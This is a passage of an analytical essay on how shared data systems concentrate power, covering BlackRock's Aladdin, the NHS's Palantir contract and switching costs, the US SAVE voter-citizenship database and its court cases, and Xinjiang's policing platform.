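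The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress in 1983 that giving its own flights preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned the owners of booking systems from ranking flights by airline and from charging competitors discriminatory fees. Regulators tightened the rules in 1992 and let them lapse in 2004, after US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems.

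The equivalent for BlackRock would be a risk model that made BlackRock's funds look safer than a competitor's. There is no documented case of this. It would also be riskier for BlackRock than biased rankings were for American, because large clients can compare Aladdin's estimates with actual losses or with another system's results. Sabre shows that a platform owner that competes with its users can be tempted to favour itself, and that a fairly simple rule can restrict this without breaking up the company. The American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank, wants to go further and separate Aladdin from BlackRock.

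### Regulators and BlackRock's reply

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned in January 2020 that the failure of a large risk system like Aladdin "could cause serious consumer harm". Since 2025, regulators have paid more attention to AI. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI might lead investors to act together in ways that make a crisis worse. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. Both 2025 reports were about AI in general, and neither found that Aladdin had caused harm.

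The European Union has gone further by supervising suppliers directly. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, its financial regulators can inspect technology companies that the financial industry critically depends on. Their first list of these companies, published that November, named 19, including Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group's data business, but not BlackRock. Regulation can also strengthen a platform like Aladdin. BlackRock's finance chief, Martin Small, said in 2026 that regulatory changes had accelerated demand for its technology, according to Funds Society's *BlackRock’s Aladdin revenues increase by 13%*.

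BlackRock replies that Aladdin only informs its clients' decisions. Rob Goldstein, BlackRock's chief operating officer, told the Financial Times in 2020 that the risk tools support portfolio managers and don't replace them, and that clients can choose rival platforms. The company's current terms say that users supply some of the inputs and are solely responsible for their decisions.

The terms set out who is legally responsible, but they don't show how independent clients' judgments are. A client that can change an assumption may still keep the default, particularly if it chose Aladdin because it lacked the experts to build its own models. Records of how often clients change BlackRock's assumptions or reject its estimates would be better evidence of their independence.

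Clients have alternatives. State Street bought the software company Charles River for $2.6 billion in 2018, and Deutsche Börse bought SimCorp for about $4.3 billion in 2023, both to compete with Aladdin. But Kirby-Tibbits and Schmit tell potential customers that such platforms are "rarely changed once in place". BlackRock keeps 97 per cent of its technology clients, according to Quartr's *BlackRock (BLK) Investor Day 2025 summary*. If that is an annual rate and it stayed constant, the average client would remain for about 33 years. Clients could be staying because they are satisfied or because they are trapped, and the retention rate can't distinguish between the two without information about what it costs to leave.

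## The NHS Federated Data Platform: why leaving a supplier is hard

The Federated Data Platform connects information that hospitals in England keep in separate computer systems, such as waiting lists, theatre bookings and bed counts. NHS England, which runs the National Health Service (NHS) there, pays the American software company Palantir to provide it. In November 2026 ministers kept Palantir as the supplier until March 2029, although two parliamentary committees had urged them to let its contract end in early 2027.

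Outsiders can't tell what it would cost a BlackRock client to leave Aladdin. They know more about the NHS's use of Palantir, because MPs questioned experts and officials about it in June 2026. The Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) is the transcript of that hearing.

### What the platform does

Staff scheduling an operation may have to open several systems to find out what the patient needs and which theatres are free. The Federated Data Platform sits on top of those systems and shows their data together without copying everything into one central database (Powell, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, 2026). It runs on Foundry, a data analysis product Palantir had already developed.

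Each NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) has its own copy of the platform, called an instance, and legally controls the data in it. So does each integrated care board, which plans and pays for care in one part of the country. NHS England runs a separate national instance, which is meant to receive data without names or NHS numbers.

Trusts can then choose from a set of applications. One of them, OPTICA, shows which patients are well enough to leave hospital and what is delaying them. Another finds unused theatre time and helps staff fill it. Others search waiting lists for people who have died, appear twice or no longer need treatment. NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* (2026) reports that 25 trusts were benefiting from OPTICA and 39 from the theatre application at the end of March 2026.

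Little of this requires AI. The waiting-list applications flag entries that meet criteria agreed in advance, which ordinary database software can do. The Department of Health and Social Care (2026) told Parliament that the platform includes some AI. Hospitals would still depend on Palantir in much the same way without it.

### From one pound to £330 million

Palantir's first NHS contract, in 2020, was for £1. The company helped to distribute ventilators and vaccines during the Covid pandemic, and later won a £23 million contract to manage Covid data. In June 2023 NHS England paid Palantir another £25 million to move its existing projects onto the planned platform, while companies were still preparing bids to build it. Computing's *'Stitch-up': NHS England awards Palantir £25m contract in closed process* reported that critics said this gave Palantir an unfair advantage.

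NHS England held an open competition for the platform itself, and in November 2023 it chose a group of companies led by Palantir, in a deal worth up to £330 million over seven years. Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS’s Federated Data Platform* reported that 26 trusts had tried a version of the platform by then, and that Palantir tended to offer its services to public bodies free or for a small fee at first. Preet Kaur Gill, the health minister who appeared at the hearing, said officials had looked for a British company that could do the work and found none.

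NHS England committed to only three of the contract's seven possible years. Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025) values this first term, which ends in February 2027, at £182 million. The government could then extend the contract by two years, and twice more by one year. The contract ends unless ministers extend it, so this is not a break clause, although people often call it one.

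### What the NHS could take with it

NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that the NHS can export its data at any time and that Palantir must help it move to another supplier. NHS England owns what it has commissioned, including the "canonical data model", which gives things like dates, beds and procedures the same meaning in every trust. Palantir still owns the Foundry software. The health minister James Frith has argued that the NHS isn't locked in, because it owns the data models, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients*.

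Owning an application doesn't guarantee that it will run on another system, though. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which each trust has a safety deposit box. A trust that switches platforms can take the applications it has built, but must leave behind some of the tools it used to build them, and may not fully understand how those tools worked. It would probably have to rebuild at least part of each application.

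Some of what Palantir has learned would be even harder to transfer. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, said it gives "know-how" entirely to Palantir. Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, told the same hearing that the company will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and what staff need to find out from their data. Much of this knowledge is probably tacit, so a new supplier would have to acquire it for itself. Shadbolt advised the MPs to get a guarantee that the data model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property.

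The NHS also needs its own experts to manage a change of supplier. NHS England says its staff already develop and run many of the platform's national products. But integrated care boards have been making cuts of 50 per cent, and Ayub Bhayat, NHS England's director of data, acknowledged that fewer digital staff would remain. Hennessy said the trusts most at risk of lock-in are those that had the least technology before the platform. They also gain the most from it.

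### How a switching cost protects a supplier

If *V* is what a system is worth to a customer, *P* is its price and *S* is the switching cost, the customer leaves its supplier only when

(*V* − *P*) for the competitor − (*V* − *P*) for the current supplier > *S*.

Suppose a trust would get £10 million of value over one contract from either its current system or a competitor's, and the competitor charges £6 million. Switching would cost £3 million: £0.5 million to transfer the data, £1.5 million to rebuild applications, £0.5 million to retrain staff and £0.5 million to run both systems during the move. The current supplier can then charge almost £9 million without losing the trust. Or it can charge £6 million and let its system deteriorate until it is worth just over £7 million.

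Open standards, which any supplier can use, would make data and applications easier to move. Even if they eliminated the cost of transferring data and rebuilding applications, the trust would still have to pay £1 million for retraining and running two systems.

| | Switching costs £3 million | Switching costs £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price the current supplier can charge for an equally good system | £9 million | £7 million |
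| Lowest value its system can have if it charges £6 million | £7 million | £9 million |
| Would the trust switch to a system worth £12 million, if both suppliers charge £6 million? | No | Yes |

The last row shows that lock-in can keep a customer from a better product even when its current supplier isn't overcharging. The trust would gain £2 million from the better system, which is less than the £3 million cost of switching but more than £1 million.

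In the same example, a supplier might offer a very low first price because it can recover the loss at renewal. If the system costs £6 million to supply for each contract and the supplier expects to charge £9 million at renewal, it can bid £3 million for the first contract and still break even. The trust then pays £12 million over two contracts, the same as it would have paid without lock-in. So the low first price is harmless in this example if suppliers compete hard enough for the contract. But a free trial that no other supplier can bid for might save the trust only £0.5 million while making it £3 million more expensive to leave.

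The calculation gives the most a supplier could gain from lock-in. It doesn't show that Palantir has overcharged the NHS or let its service get worse. A customer the size of NHS England can also bargain, and a supplier that treats it badly may lose other government work.

### Has the platform helped hospitals?

Ministers deciding whether to leave the supplier also need to know how much the platform benefits patients. NHS England reported in June 2026 that hospitals using the theatre application had operated on 111,589 more patients than before they had it. It also reported that, after trusts adopted OPTICA, patients who stayed more than a week spent 13.6 per cent fewer days in hospital once they were well enough to leave.

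Both figures compare hospitals before and after they began using the software. If delays were already falling everywhere, this comparison would show an improvement even with software that had no effect. The Health Foundation, an independent health think tank, therefore compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that didn't. Its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, wrote in July 2026 that it had found no meaningful difference. Trusts that adopted OPTICA were already improving gradually and continued to do so at about the same rate. One trust had reported that OPTICA cut delays for its longest-staying patients by 37 per cent, but the Health Foundation found that that trust's performance had got markedly worse. Dixon added that OPTICA might still help staff in other ways.

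The Office for Statistics Regulation points out in *Health Foundation analysis of the impact of the Optimised Patient Tracking* that the Health Foundation's analysis included everyone in hospital, while NHS England's counted only those who stayed more than seven days, the group OPTICA is meant for. A benefit limited to long-staying patients could be hard to see in figures for all patients.

The Office for Statistics Regulation had already looked into the platform's claimed benefits more generally. Its *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*, published on 22 July, notes that NHS England cannot infer cause and effect from its before-and-after comparisons because it did not control for other changes. NHS England agreed to say so clearly beside the figures and to publish results for individual trusts. The campaign group Foxglove found that nearly a third of trusts using the theatre application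 did fewer procedures afterwards, but this before-and-after comparison has the same weakness.

Waiting-list figures can mislead in another way. By March 2026 trusts had used one of the applications to remove nearly a million people from waiting lists. Hennessy said that removing "ghost patients", such as those who have already been treated, shortens the list without necessarily getting anyone else treated sooner. He added that trusts can do this with other software.

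It is also unclear how many trusts use the platform. NHS England counted 139 as live in June 2026, but 52 of them used none of the platform's applications, according to The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract*. The Week took the figure from the London Review of Books, which attributed it to a health department official. In November, 29 trusts NHS England had listed as benefiting told the Guardian that they hadn't launched the platform or didn't use its applications, according to UA.News' *29 NHS trusts have not launched or do not use Palantir system*. NHS England had said its list included trusts that used the platform only for internal analysis and reporting. It later removed the claim that 137 trusts were benefiting, UA.News reported.

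The platform may also cost more than it saves. TechRadar's *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS’s fragmented governance problem?* reports that the government's infrastructure authority now expects it to cost £1.1 billion over its lifetime and bring £808 million in benefits, or 73p for every pound spent. These figures are second-hand, from an article by an executive at another technology company. A minister had told MPs in April that the benefits could reach £2.4 billion. NHS England points out that the same authority gave the programme its top rating, green, in July 2025, but that rating shows whether a project is on track, not whether it is worth the money.

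If the £1.1 billion figure is right, at least two thirds of it lies outside the £330 million contract with Palantir. A new supplier might not reduce those other costs much. Better evidence will take time. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, is studying the platform as part of *Integrating patient records* but has not yet reported. Imperial College London's independent evaluation is due to finish in 2029, the year the contract ends.

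### The decision to keep Palantir until 2029

Parliament's science and technology committee called Palantir's role in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness", according to Pulse Today's *Government urged to end Palantir contract before single patient record is developed*. The committee urged ministers to end the NHS contract in 2027. The health committee made the same recommendation in July 2026, citing public mistrust, contested benefits and the existence of alternatives. Some of the mistrust comes from Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. Frith acknowledged that the mistrust was leading patients to opt out of sharing their data for research and planning, which is a drawback of staying with Palantir.

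To leave in 2027, the NHS would have had to start early. Choosing Palantir had taken more than 15 months, and Rob Thompson, the department's chief digital officer, told MPs that replacing a system like this can take one to three years. He said that meanwhile the NHS would have to stop developing the old platform so that the new one could catch up. At the June hearing, the MP Ben Coleman repeatedly asked whether a new supplier could be ready by March if ministers waited until December to decide. Bhayat wouldn't say, because officials were still reviewing the contract.

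When the review ended in the autumn, it reportedly found that removing Palantir would be too disruptive and that no one could practically replace it within four months. That may well be true, but the government had let most of the available time pass. Switching would have been easier if officials had begun preparing a replacement in 2025.

Foxglove replied that no one needed to replace Palantir in four months. According to *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (Hegarty, 2026), Palantir must support the service for up to 24 months after the contract ends. That support could have lasted until about March 2029, the date ministers eventually chose. The main difference is that ending the contract in 2027 would have put the NHS on course to leave, or at least to hold a new competition, two years sooner.

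Frith announced the extension on 16 November and called it "a bridge, not the destination". *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months. The government wants open standards and more opportunities for British technology, but Frith didn't say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir welcomed the decision. *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief lobbyist told MPs the company would use the time to improve its position for future contracts.

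The new timetable is tight too. A competition that takes 18 months would finish between January and June 2029, at most three months before Palantir's contract ends that March, and possibly after it. Unless the 18 months includes the move to a new supplier, the NHS will probably need Palantir's transition support or another extension. Hospitals could therefore still be using Palantir's software well after March 2029, even if another company wins.

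### Customers who left, and customers who never joined

Other parts of government have left Palantir. The housing ministry replaced the company's software for Homes for Ukraine, which matched refugees with hosts, by bringing the work in-house. The ministry says this saved millions, according to *One end date is not an exit*, in europeanpowell's personal newsletter tracking Palantir's British contracts. The newsletter also reports that five police forces in the East Midlands ended a trial and that the Cabinet Office dropped a border tool in 2024. The housing ministry's exit is the most relevant to the NHS because the ministry replaced a system it already relied on.

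Greater Manchester shows that the NHS can build an alternative. Its integrated care board uses a system built from several suppliers' components, so it can replace one without losing the rest. Hennessy said the system can do anything the Palantir platform does for a care board and also includes data from family doctors and social care. However, Gill pointed out that Greater Manchester's hospitals use the Palantir platform, and Thompson said most hospitals have nothing as good. The care board also never had to leave Palantir, so its success is little evidence of how much leaving would cost.

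London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, stopped a £50 million contract between Palantir and the city's police in May 2026, before the police could come to depend on the company. He cited concerns about how the police had chosen Palantir, which responded with legal action, according to The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029*.

Palantir's position has grown stronger elsewhere. Find Tender's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* lists a £240.6 million contract with the Ministry of Defence that also runs until March 2029. The newsletter says the ministry awarded the contract without competition, at more than three times the value of the previous agreement. The newsletter also cites a report that the grid operator considered itself too reliant on Palantir to hold a competition. If that is accurate, the grid operator is a clearer case of lock-in than the NHS.

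### Who controls the platform?

Palantir says its customers control their data. When Palantir won the contract, its chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company's software puts the customer "in full control", according to Computer Weekly's *Palantir awarded NHS FDP data contract*. Under the contract, Palantir may process data only as the NHS directs. It may not sell the data or use them to train an AI model or develop other products.

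Some of the supplier's engineers, however, can see identifiable data. Wrigley said these engineers had received administrator access to an area that data pass through before reaching the national instance. Gill replied that the access is temporary and logged, and that a document had mistakenly mentioned only NHS staff. A separate team within NHS England checks the logs.

These rules limit what Palantir can do with patients' data, but they don't make the company easy to replace. The contract may also leave the NHS without control over smaller matters. NHS England's chief executive, Jim Mackey, wants Palantir to get approval before making claims about the platform's benefits, but he told MPs that this looked hard to enforce under the contract, according to Head Topics' *Palantir Told to Clear NHS Benefit Claims for Federated Data Platform*.

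NHS England has gained influence as well. In October 2025 it told trusts they should start using the platform by 2028–29. Wrigley took this to mean they would have to give up their own systems, but Bhayat said NHS England had since made clear that trusts could keep better local tools. NHS England would still have this influence over trusts if ministers replaced Palantir with a British company. Hennessy would rather NHS England set common standards and let trusts and care boards choose their own software.

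## The SAVE database: linking US government records to check voters

A government that runs its own shared data system can gain control through it without depending on a supplier. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) rebuilt SAVE, a system for checking whether immigrants qualify for benefits, so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their voter rolls. A federal judge ruled the new version unlawful in June 2026, but in September the Supreme Court let the government use it again while the case continues.

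### From single checks to whole voter rolls

Congress ordered the creation of SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) in 1986. For almost 40 years, officials checked a person's immigration status by entering a number that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had given that person, and SAVE looked it up, mainly in DHS's own records. According to *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., SAVE usually couldn't confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because DHS had no immigration records on them. It also couldn't search by Social Security number or check more than one person at a time.

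States have used SAVE to check voters since 2005, as the government told the Supreme Court in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (Sauer, 2026). But checking a whole voter roll was impractical. At one minute per voter, checking Texas's 18 million voters would have taken 150 people a year, even if the state had known everyone's immigration number.

In May 2025 DHS connected SAVE to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let officials upload a whole list at once. A search now works like this:

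1. A state official uploads a spreadsheet of voters' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, or only the last four digits of each number.
2. DHS passes the list to the Social Security Administration. It reports whether each detail matches its records, and whether those records list the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead.
3. If the records match but don't confirm that the person is a living citizen, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst reviews any case that remains unresolved.
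4. The state receives a result for each voter. If SAVE can't confirm that someone is a citizen, DHS tells the state to ask that voter for proof or supply more information.

When a state searches with only the last four digits of a person's Social Security number and the Social Security Administration finds a match, the agency sends DHS the full number for DHS's own records.

SAVE mainly links records. The computer compares details, reads a citizenship code and follows fixed rules, and people handle the hard cases. None of the steps described in court requires AI, though AI might help analysts read old paper files. SAVE can now check a whole state's voters because DHS linked two databases and added a way to upload lists.

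On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos", barriers that keep one agency from using another's data, on the grounds that they hide waste and fraud. Five days later, in an order about elections, he told DHS to give states a free way to check voters' citizenship. According to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026), the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team Trump had set up to cut spending, helped DHS add bulk searches to SAVE.

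SAVE does more than check voters. Sauer told the court that federal agencies had submitted more than 298 million requests, mostly in bulk with Social Security numbers, and that states also use the system for benefits and driving licences.

### The barrier between agencies

Congress had kept agencies' files apart on purpose. In the 1960s, supporters of a national data centre proposed combining agencies' records in one computer system, probably using Social Security numbers to identify people. They hoped for better statistics at lower cost. The plan caused a public outcry, and Congress held hearings that effectively killed it. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, who heard the SAVE case, traced the Privacy Act of 1974 back to this dispute in her June 2026 ruling, which Sauer attached to his application. Congress was also responding to abuses such as enemies lists and spying on activists, according to *Resisting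 the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026), an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Under the Act, an agency generally may not give someone's record to another agency without that person's consent. One exception is for a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that plans a new use must announce it and give the public at least 30 days to comment. In 1988 Congress required agencies to have a written agreement before matching records by computer, and specified that nothing in the new law authorised a national data bank.

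DHS and the Social Security Administration launched the new SAVE without first publishing notices about it. In internal reviews in July and September 2025, DHS described the change as not complying with the Privacy Act. The agencies published the notices that autumn, after opponents had sued. Tens of thousands of people objected, NPR reported, but the agencies didn't change their plans.

Keeping agencies' files separate limits power, even when each agency collected its data lawfully. Suppose an official wants to put pressure on a woman who organises protests. The tax office knows where she works, a public health insurer knows what treatment she has had, and the immigration service knows that her husband's visa is about to expire. If the files are separate, the official has to persuade three agencies to help, and staff at any of them might refuse. One search may be enough once the files are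 linked. The official could even search everyone's records to find who would be easiest to threaten. Police in parts of China already use linked databases to pick out people to watch.

Keeping government records separate also causes problems. A state couldn't use the old SAVE to confirm that a voter born in Ohio was a citizen, and someone could claim a benefit from one agency by giving it information that another agency's records showed to be false. Agencies can reduce these problems without pooling all their data. Estonia's agencies, for example, exchange records without a central database.

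### How often is SAVE wrong?

NPR reported that by April 2026 states had run more than 60 million voters' records through the new SAVE, which had flagged about 21,000 people as potential noncitizens. Sauer's application gives later figures of 65 million voters confirmed as citizens and 28,635 flagged. SAVE therefore flagged at most about one voter in 2,000, and the check had no visible effect on nearly everyone else.

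Registered noncitizens are very rare, so almost everyone SAVE checks on the voter rolls is a citizen, and even a tiny error rate can affect many of them. If SAVE wrongly flagged one citizen in ten thousand, checking 60 million records would produce about 6,000 false flags, even with no noncitizens on the rolls.

Suppose 6,000 of the 60 million voters are noncitizens, and SAVE finds 90 per cent of them, or 5,400. The table shows how the share of flags that are false depends on the error rate.

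| Citizens wrongly flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 5,400 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 53% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 | 5,400 | 10% |

In the middle row, SAVE correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of citizens, yet slightly more than half the people it flags are citizens. An official should therefore treat a flag as a reason to check the person's citizenship.

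The government hasn't published SAVE's real error rate, but results from Texas give a rough idea of it. Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that SAVE flagged 2,724 of the state's 18 million voters. Officials later found that about 20 per cent of those flagged, roughly 545 people, were citizens, and reinstated them. That is one wrongly flagged voter in 33,000. If every flag had been false, the rate would have been one in 6,600, so the true rate in Texas lies between the two. Even the lower rate would mean about 1,800 wrongly flagged citizens among 60 million voters.

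The Texas count of 545 false flags is probably too low. Counties gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship and removed anyone who didn't reply in time, so the figures don't distinguish noncitizens from citizens who had moved or overlooked the letter. The state referred 117 of the flagged voters for investigation of possible illegal voting, less than a quarter of the number it had confirmed were wrongly flagged.

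Anthony Nel, one of the citizens removed, was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager when his parents did. He missed the deadline to prove his citizenship. He got back on the roll by renewing his passport and showing it to county officials, and voted in the spring of 2026.

Naturalised citizens like Nel are much more likely than the average voter to be wrongly flagged. Many immigrants get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and they don't have to tell the Social Security Administration when their status changes. The agency warned that its citizenship data were accurate for its own purposes but might be out of date for others. SAVE can therefore match the right person and still return the wrong citizenship status, which better matching software wouldn't fix. If one voter in ten were a naturalised citizen and all 6,000 false flags in the example fell on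 this group, each of them would have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrongly flagged. Correcting the record in advance may also be difficult. One Virginia voter told the court they had tried to do so before the November 2025 elections and failed.

### The court case

The League of Women Voters, a voting rights group, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026, Judge Sooknanan ruled that DHS had no authority to create the new version of SAVE and that the system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make decisions. She ordered the government to stop using it.

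The government switched the new features off. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had sued DHS before the overhaul because they couldn't get answers to most of their questions about voters from the old SAVE. DHS settled in November 2025, promising to keep the bulk searches and the use of Social Security numbers. In July 2026 a Florida judge enforced that promise, so these four states got some of the features back, but no other state did.

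On 4 September the appeals court refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. On 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it, with three justices dissenting. According to the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the suspension lasts until the appeals court decides the case and the Supreme Court deals with any further appeal. According to Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms*, the majority thought the government would probably win, but the Court hasn't made a final decision on whether SAVE is lawful.

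The outcome may depend on a 1996 law that requires the immigration service to answer when another government body asks about someone's citizenship. The law also bars restrictions on sharing such information, regardless of other laws. Sauer argues that DHS needs Social Security records to give a useful answer about most Americans, so the law must allow it to use those records. He adds that states have a legal duty to keep their voter rolls accurate. The challengers reply that Congress never authorised a master database of citizens, and that other laws still restrict how agencies reuse people's private data.

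The two sides also disagree about who is responsible when a citizen loses her registration. Sauer points out that SAVE never declares anyone a noncitizen. It only reports that it can't confirm someone's citizenship, and the state decides what to do. The appeals court answered that states respond to these reports in predictable ways, since they use SAVE to decide who is eligible. Dahl's comparison supports the court. Without the flag, Nel's county would almost certainly have left him on the roll, so DHS had some power over his registration even though it didn't remove him.

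Sauer argues that people suffer no injury a court can recognise when agencies share Social Security data with each other. If the Supreme Court agreed, people might be unable to challenge such sharing until they had lost something else, such as a registration or a benefit. The limits Congress set on data sharing in 1974 would then depend much more on agencies' willingness to respect them.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in her dissent that the majority had considered the harm to the government but not to lawful voters. The majority thought the immediate effect would be limited, because federal law bans systematic removals from voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election. States could still use SAVE to look into individual voters during that period.

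### Voter files and the November 2026 elections

States that wanted to use SAVE uploaded their voter lists voluntarily. The Justice Department also demanded complete voter files, including Social Security numbers, from other states and sued many that refused. A judge dismissed its case against one of them, Delaware, in November 2026. Elisabeth Frost, a lawyer who opposed the department in that case, said that all 28 federal district courts with active cases had rejected its demands, according to WHYY's *Judge rejects feds' attempt to obtain Delaware's private voting data*.

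In October a judge in Washington struck down the whole policy of collecting these files to compare them with immigration records. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports her reasoning that the Justice Department had relied on voting laws that Congress passed to protect the right to vote, not to take it away. The department has appealed.

On 31 March 2026 Trump also ordered DHS to compile its own list of adult citizens in every state, using SAVE and other federal records. In August the Supreme Court let work on the order proceed but warned that the government's measures would not necessarily be lawful, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges*. The Postal Service then issued a rule under which states would have to hand over voters' names and addresses if they wanted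 it to deliver their postal ballots. Two judges blocked the rule. Wang (2026) reported in *GOP state officials push to revive Trump's mail voting restrictions* that the administration isn't appealing against the broader decision, but 12 Republican state attorneys general are.

Five weeks before the election, the search for noncitizens had not led to enough removals from the voter rolls to meaningfully affect the results, according to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026). In mid-October, the federal government sent California a list of about 20,000 registered voters who it said were probably not citizens, and sued to have their ballots set aside. It also warned local officials that they could be prosecuted for counting those ballots.

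The errors in this list show what can go wrong when officials combine records that different agencies collected for different purposes, though they don't measure SAVE's accuracy, because DHS had drawn on several sources. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* that researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that 42 per cent of the names weren't on the state's current voter roll, and that the list included naturalised citizens. Santa Cruz County received 81 names, some with dates of birth as late as 2044. NDTV's *Trump Tried To 'Interfere' In US Polls With 'Non-Citizen Voters' List* reports that in Nevada, federal officials cut nearly 16,000 names to 185 after checking by hand, but all 185 turned out to be citizens.

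A federal judge refused to set the California ballots aside, and an appeals court agreed. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The same day, Judge Tanya Chutkan temporarily barred the government from sending states lists of suspected noncitizens or asking them not to count those people's ballots, as The Straits Times' *Judge blocks Trump administration from pressuring states over non-citizen voting* reported. But another appeals court ruling that day allowed the government to keep threatening election officials with prosecution.

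California counted the votes, Democrats won control of Congress, and the Justice Department dropped its lawsuit. It did not withdraw the subpoenas prosecutors had sent to several California counties for records of how officials had responded to its demands. Prosecutors have also charged dozens of people with voting or registering illegally, so the search has found some real cases, but all the available evidence indicates that they are very rare.

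### Tax, health and immigration records

Schwartz and Trujillo describe the voter checks as the last of three waves of data sharing. In the first, DOGE gained access to records across the government. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over their access continued. In the second wave, agencies began sharing data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people. ICE sought addresses from the tax service and personal details from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

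DHS has also created what Reichmann calls a "data lake" for information that may concern immigrants. It includes tax, employment and medical records, as well as the Social Security numbers of millions of Americans. The data lake is closer to the national data centre of the 1960s than SAVE is, because it holds different kinds of records in one place, while SAVE looks up the answer to one question.

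In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir, which also runs the NHS platform, about $30 million to build ImmigrationOS. The software is meant to help ICE choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country and manage deportations. AI could matter more here than in SAVE, because deciding whom to pursue first may involve predicting where someone lives or how likely an arrest is to succeed. But those predictions would still depend on which records ICE is allowed to see.

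### Did the courts and states stop it?

The courts and states prevented the government from using its linked records to decide whose ballots counted in November 2026, but they have only delayed the linking itself. Sooknanan's ruling kept the new SAVE switched off in most states for about three months, and the government may now use it until the appeals are over, which could take many months. The 90-day ban on systematic removals ended with the election, so the states that use SAVE (27, according to NDTV) can again remove voters in bulk until the next federal election approaches.

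States could resist because they run elections and keep their own voter files. Delaware could refuse to hand over its file, and the federal government had to ask a court for it. No state can withhold Social Security or tax records, because the federal government already holds them. People depend on judges, Congress and agency officials to keep those records separate.

SAVE's new powers are not yet entrenched. The government disabled most of them soon after the June ruling, and the appeals court could order it to disable them again. The new Congress can hold hearings on how DHS compiled its lists, although it would probably need Trump's signature to change the law before 2029. The copying of data will be harder to undo, because turning off the link between two databases does not remove the Social Security numbers that DHS has already added to its own records.

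## Surveillance in China: data systems and the control of protest

In Xinjiang, in western China, police have used linked records to decide whom to question and detain, without facing the kind of court challenge that interrupted SAVE. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps by 2019. One of the authorities' main tools was a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform.

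Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, obtained the mobile app that officials used to communicate with the platform and hired a German security company to reverse-engineer it. The researchers could see the tasks the app assigned to officials, but because they didn't log in or connect to the police servers, they couldn't see how the central system analysed its data.

### From a petrol pump to a police visit

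The platform combined records from street cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and home visits. Officials added details such as height, blood type, bank account and family members. The platform linked all this to each person's national identity number.

From July 2016, for example, drivers in Xinjiang had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol. If the buyer was not the car's registered owner, the platform alerted an official, who had to find out why. The official chose a reason from a menu, such as a borrowed car, and recorded whether the police should investigate further.

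Other alerts concerned people who used an unusual amount of electricity, stayed abroad too long, or had a relative with a new phone number. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, such as those who avoided their neighbours and seldom used the front door. It also treated 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

Checkpoints identified people by their identity cards or faces, and some also secretly read their phones' identifying numbers. When a checkpoint identified someone on a list, the app could direct officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. One man told Human Rights Watch that he could go anywhere for a week after his release from detention, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping centre. Police advised him to stay out of public places and explained that the list changed every day.

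Facial recognition is AI, but most of the platform's alerts seemed to follow simple "if A, then B" rules. The alerts also created a huge amount of work. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor residents. The app scored officials on the tasks they completed, and officials who seemed disloyal risked detention. The app therefore gave senior officials more control over junior ones as well as the public.

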